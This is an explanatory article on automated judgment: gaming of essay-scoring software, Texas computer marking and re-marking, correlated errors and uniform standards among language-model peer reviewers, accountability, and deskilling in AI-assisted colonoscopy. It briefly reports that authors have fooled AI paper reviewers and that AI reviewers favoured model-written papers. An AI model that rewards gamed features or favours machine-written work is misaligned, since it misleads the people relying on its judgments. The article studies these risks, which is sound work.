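High agreement with human judges does not protect software from being gamed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students write well and use rare words, while another 50 use rare words but write badly. Software that gives high marks for rare words is right about 80% of the students it rewards. If 200 other weak writers then memorise a vocabulary list, the same software rewards 450 students and is right about only 44% of them. The Enron emails were already written, so they could not change in response to the classifier, but students and scientists can change how they write. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei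 and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors have fooled AI reviewers of scientific papers.

Even a tired examiner can notice something she was not looking for. Perelman recalls that human readers at a New York college once spotted a batch of essays that repeated the same connecting words in the same order. Developers usually build a detector for a trick after somebody has noticed it, and Cahill and colleagues describe this cycle of tricks and repairs as a common pattern. The best defence of automated marking is that developers can make these repairs and that people still read some of the essays. Human markers also have preferences that students learn to satisfy.

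### How Texas marks its tests now

In spring 2024, software alone marked about 72% of the answers in the Texas reading tests. People marked a random tenth, plus unusual-looking answers and those with the lowest software confidence scores. When a person marked an answer, that score was final. Other states have similar arrangements, and World Journal's *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評* reports that New Jersey extended computer marking in 2026.

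Schools in Texas increasingly dispute test results. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 64,489 requests for human re-marking of reading tests this spring, up from 21,620 last year and 2,758 in 2024. The state raised more than 13,300 scores. Software had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%, although people mark only about a quarter of the answers. That does not prove that people mark worse, because they receive the difficult answers and districts choose which tests to send.

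Districts choose carefully which tests to submit for re-marking, because they pay $50 if the score stays the same. In Dallas, 34% of more than 5,100 re-marked tests received a higher score. The agency says that corrections affected less than 0.5% of all written answers in the reading tests. That figure is not an error rate, because most of the answers never had a second reading. The agency also says that marking everything by hand would cost another $15–20 million a year.

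Some school districts have also adapted to the re-marking rules. The state now re-marks an essay for free when a student is one point short of the next performance level, so one district submitted students who were two points short, an official there told reporters. According to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), another district used its own statistical model to decide which schools' tests to send.

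### When every reviewer misses the same fault

Suppose that each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of fault 30% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the time. If the three are identical copies of one model, they all miss it 30% of the time. With ten independent reviewers the figure falls to about six in a million, while with ten copies it is still 30%. Each reviewer is exactly as accurate in one panel as in the other, so a test that examines them one at a time would find no difference.

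Reviewers on real panels share some of their errors but not all. A model can give different answers when it reviews the same paper twice, and human experts share training and fashions. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults, including 10% that nobody in the field can see, and that reviewers miss the rest independently. Three reviewers would then all miss about 11% of faults, and adding more reviewers could not bring that below 10%. Replacing human reviewers with a model therefore does less harm in a profession whose members already think alike.

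Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

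Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to choose them too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found that they sometimes agreed because the test was flawed and their answer was not actually wrong.

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

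In the same benchmark, however, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although a vote could not reveal which one. A panel that looks for faults does not have to vote. If one model reports that a table contradicts the conclusion, an editor can check the paper. Shared errors therefore matter less when a person can check each finding than when an editor only counts recommendations.

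Authors also lose their second chance if every institution relies on similar models. A scientist whose paper one journal rejects can usually send it to another, where different referees may like it. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable. Earlier theoretical work also argues that applicants as a group need not lose, because the firms still hire about as many people, but an applicant whom every firm rejects has nowhere else to apply.

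### Reviews that sound alike

Baumann and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They measured similarity by turning each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. For 60 papers, they generated new AI reviews. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The AI reviewers also reused questions. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

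Two good referees should both mention a fatal error, so similar reviews are not necessarily bad. The AI reviewers' scores are more worrying, because they correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Scores from two human referees at a journal correlate at about 0.34. The AI reviewers therefore shared a standard that differed from the human reviewers' standard.

Several papers suggest that this standard favours conventional work, though none of the evidence is strong. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models put technical soundness before novelty and may have penalised innovation. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes papers that AI reviewers kept scoring low through repeated revisions, although human reviewers had given them middling scores and ICLR had accepted one. It also found that AI reviewers preferred papers written by models. When people judged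 15 pairs whose scores differed most, they chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3%.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that the models' ratings did not distinguish papers a conference chose for talks from those it accepted only as posters. The paper cautions against concluding that models cannot recognise excellence, because the choice of talks also depends on discussion and on how many fit in the programme. Human referees have also struggled to identify the strongest accepted papers. At NeurIPS in 2014, their scores did not predict which accepted papers would collect more citations.

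People sometimes want uniform judgments. A student's mark should not depend on who reads her essay, and software that applies one standard to everybody is fairer in that respect than many markers who each apply their own. Disagreement is more useful in science. If one referee in five likes an odd paper, a journal will eventually publish it, and other scientists can find out whether the referee was right.

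### Who answers for the verdict

An expert who signs a review accepts responsibility for it. The partner who signs an audit opinion on a company's accounts does so in the firm's name, and investors may be able to sue if the audit was careless. A physician who signs a report on a scan answers to the patient and to the body that licensed her. An American lawyer who hands over documents certifies that he made a reasonable inquiry, and a court can penalise him if he did not.

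A signature matters most to people who cannot check the work themselves. In the LinkedIn ruling of June 2026, the judge let the company withhold its estimates of what its language-model tool had missed. The other side must therefore rely largely on the lawyers' certification, which covers thousands of decisions that no lawyer made individually. The ruling leaves responsibility with the lawyers, whatever software they use.

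ICML also held people responsible when it rejected the papers of reviewers who had broken its rules on language models. In Texas, the state, rather than an individual marker, is responsible for test scores. Software alone marks most answers, although a spokesman for the state's education agency told reporters that "human experts drive the scoring". When a family complains, the district can ask for a human re-mark, and the state corrects the score if the complaint is right.

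An institution can answer for a machine's verdicts if it offers an appeal and compensates people for mistakes. A software company could do the same by promising compensation for every error. This works only when errors are discovered. A company with false accounts may collapse, which reveals the auditor's error, but a researcher whose paper was wrongly rejected can rarely prove that the rejection was a mistake. Baumann and colleagues list accountability among the questions that would remain even if AI reviewers were diverse and impossible to fool.

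A signature can also become a formality. Someone who has to sign 100 automated reviews in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, while OpenAI's contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on one critique of a short piece of code. Readers can then tell from the signature who will take the blame, but not whether anyone checked the review. Signing may still do some good, because the risk of blame gives the signer a reason to check a sample.

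### Do experts lose their skill?

Reviewing also gives the reviewer practice. A doctor performing a colonoscopy uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she looks. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study covered only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the software.

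*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

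A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (June 2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
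|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their higher rate after AI than before it is misleading, because the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 procedures after AI. Adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rates before and after AI were about the same. The trial therefore gives no sign that the software taught them anything lasting or made them worse.

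The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. And since AI did not help those doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to depend on it.

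A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if doctors with AI find more cancers and the software is always available. It could also regularly schedule some procedures without AI to keep doctors in practice. Accepting that loss is harder to justify if the expert's job is to catch the software's mistakes, because she then needs the skill most when the software fails.

### Where new judgements come from

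Suppose physicians learn this year that a common drug damages the kidneys of older patients. Those who review a chatbot's answers then mark down any that recommend it, and a model trained on their reviews learns to do the same. If the developer stopped using human reviewers last year, it has only old reviews, in which physicians approved of the drug, and new ones, in which the model applies the same old standard. Because the model wrote many of these reviews, its agreement with them remains excellent.

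In this case the developer can easily fix the problem by adding the warning to the model's instructions. The model would then apply it everywhere at once, while some physicians might take years to change their habits. But many standards change without an announcement. When a new kind of work appears, some reviewers accept it, others object, and after some argument most of them agree on what to require. If copies of one model review all the work, they may all judge it the same way from the first day, with no disagreement to show that there was anything to discuss.

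State examinations show how much automated review can depend on new human judgements. New Hampshire had used software to mark most of its students' essays for at least five years when it introduced new essay questions in 2024. Gibson (2024), in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reports that the state went back to human markers for a year because nobody had trained the software on the new questions. The state would then use the human scores to train the software for later years. Texas retrains its software during each test on new human scores for a random sample of current answers, so that it reflects how students write and how people mark that year.

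Texas can do this while employing far fewer markers. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. With more than three million essays, the random sample still gave the state almost 300,000 human-scored essays. A journal that receives 300 manuscripts a year would get only 30 human-reviewed manuscripts from the same policy. If a new kind of fault appeared in 5% of manuscripts, the journal's human referees would see one or two examples a year.

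Reviewers who delegate their work to AI also reduce the supply of human-written reviews. ReviewRL and similar systems were trained on ICLR's public archive on the assumption that people had written the reviews. A detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. A model trained on the newest reviews would therefore learn some of its standards from earlier models. Developers can remove the reviews that a detector flags, but they will keep any that it mistakes for human work.
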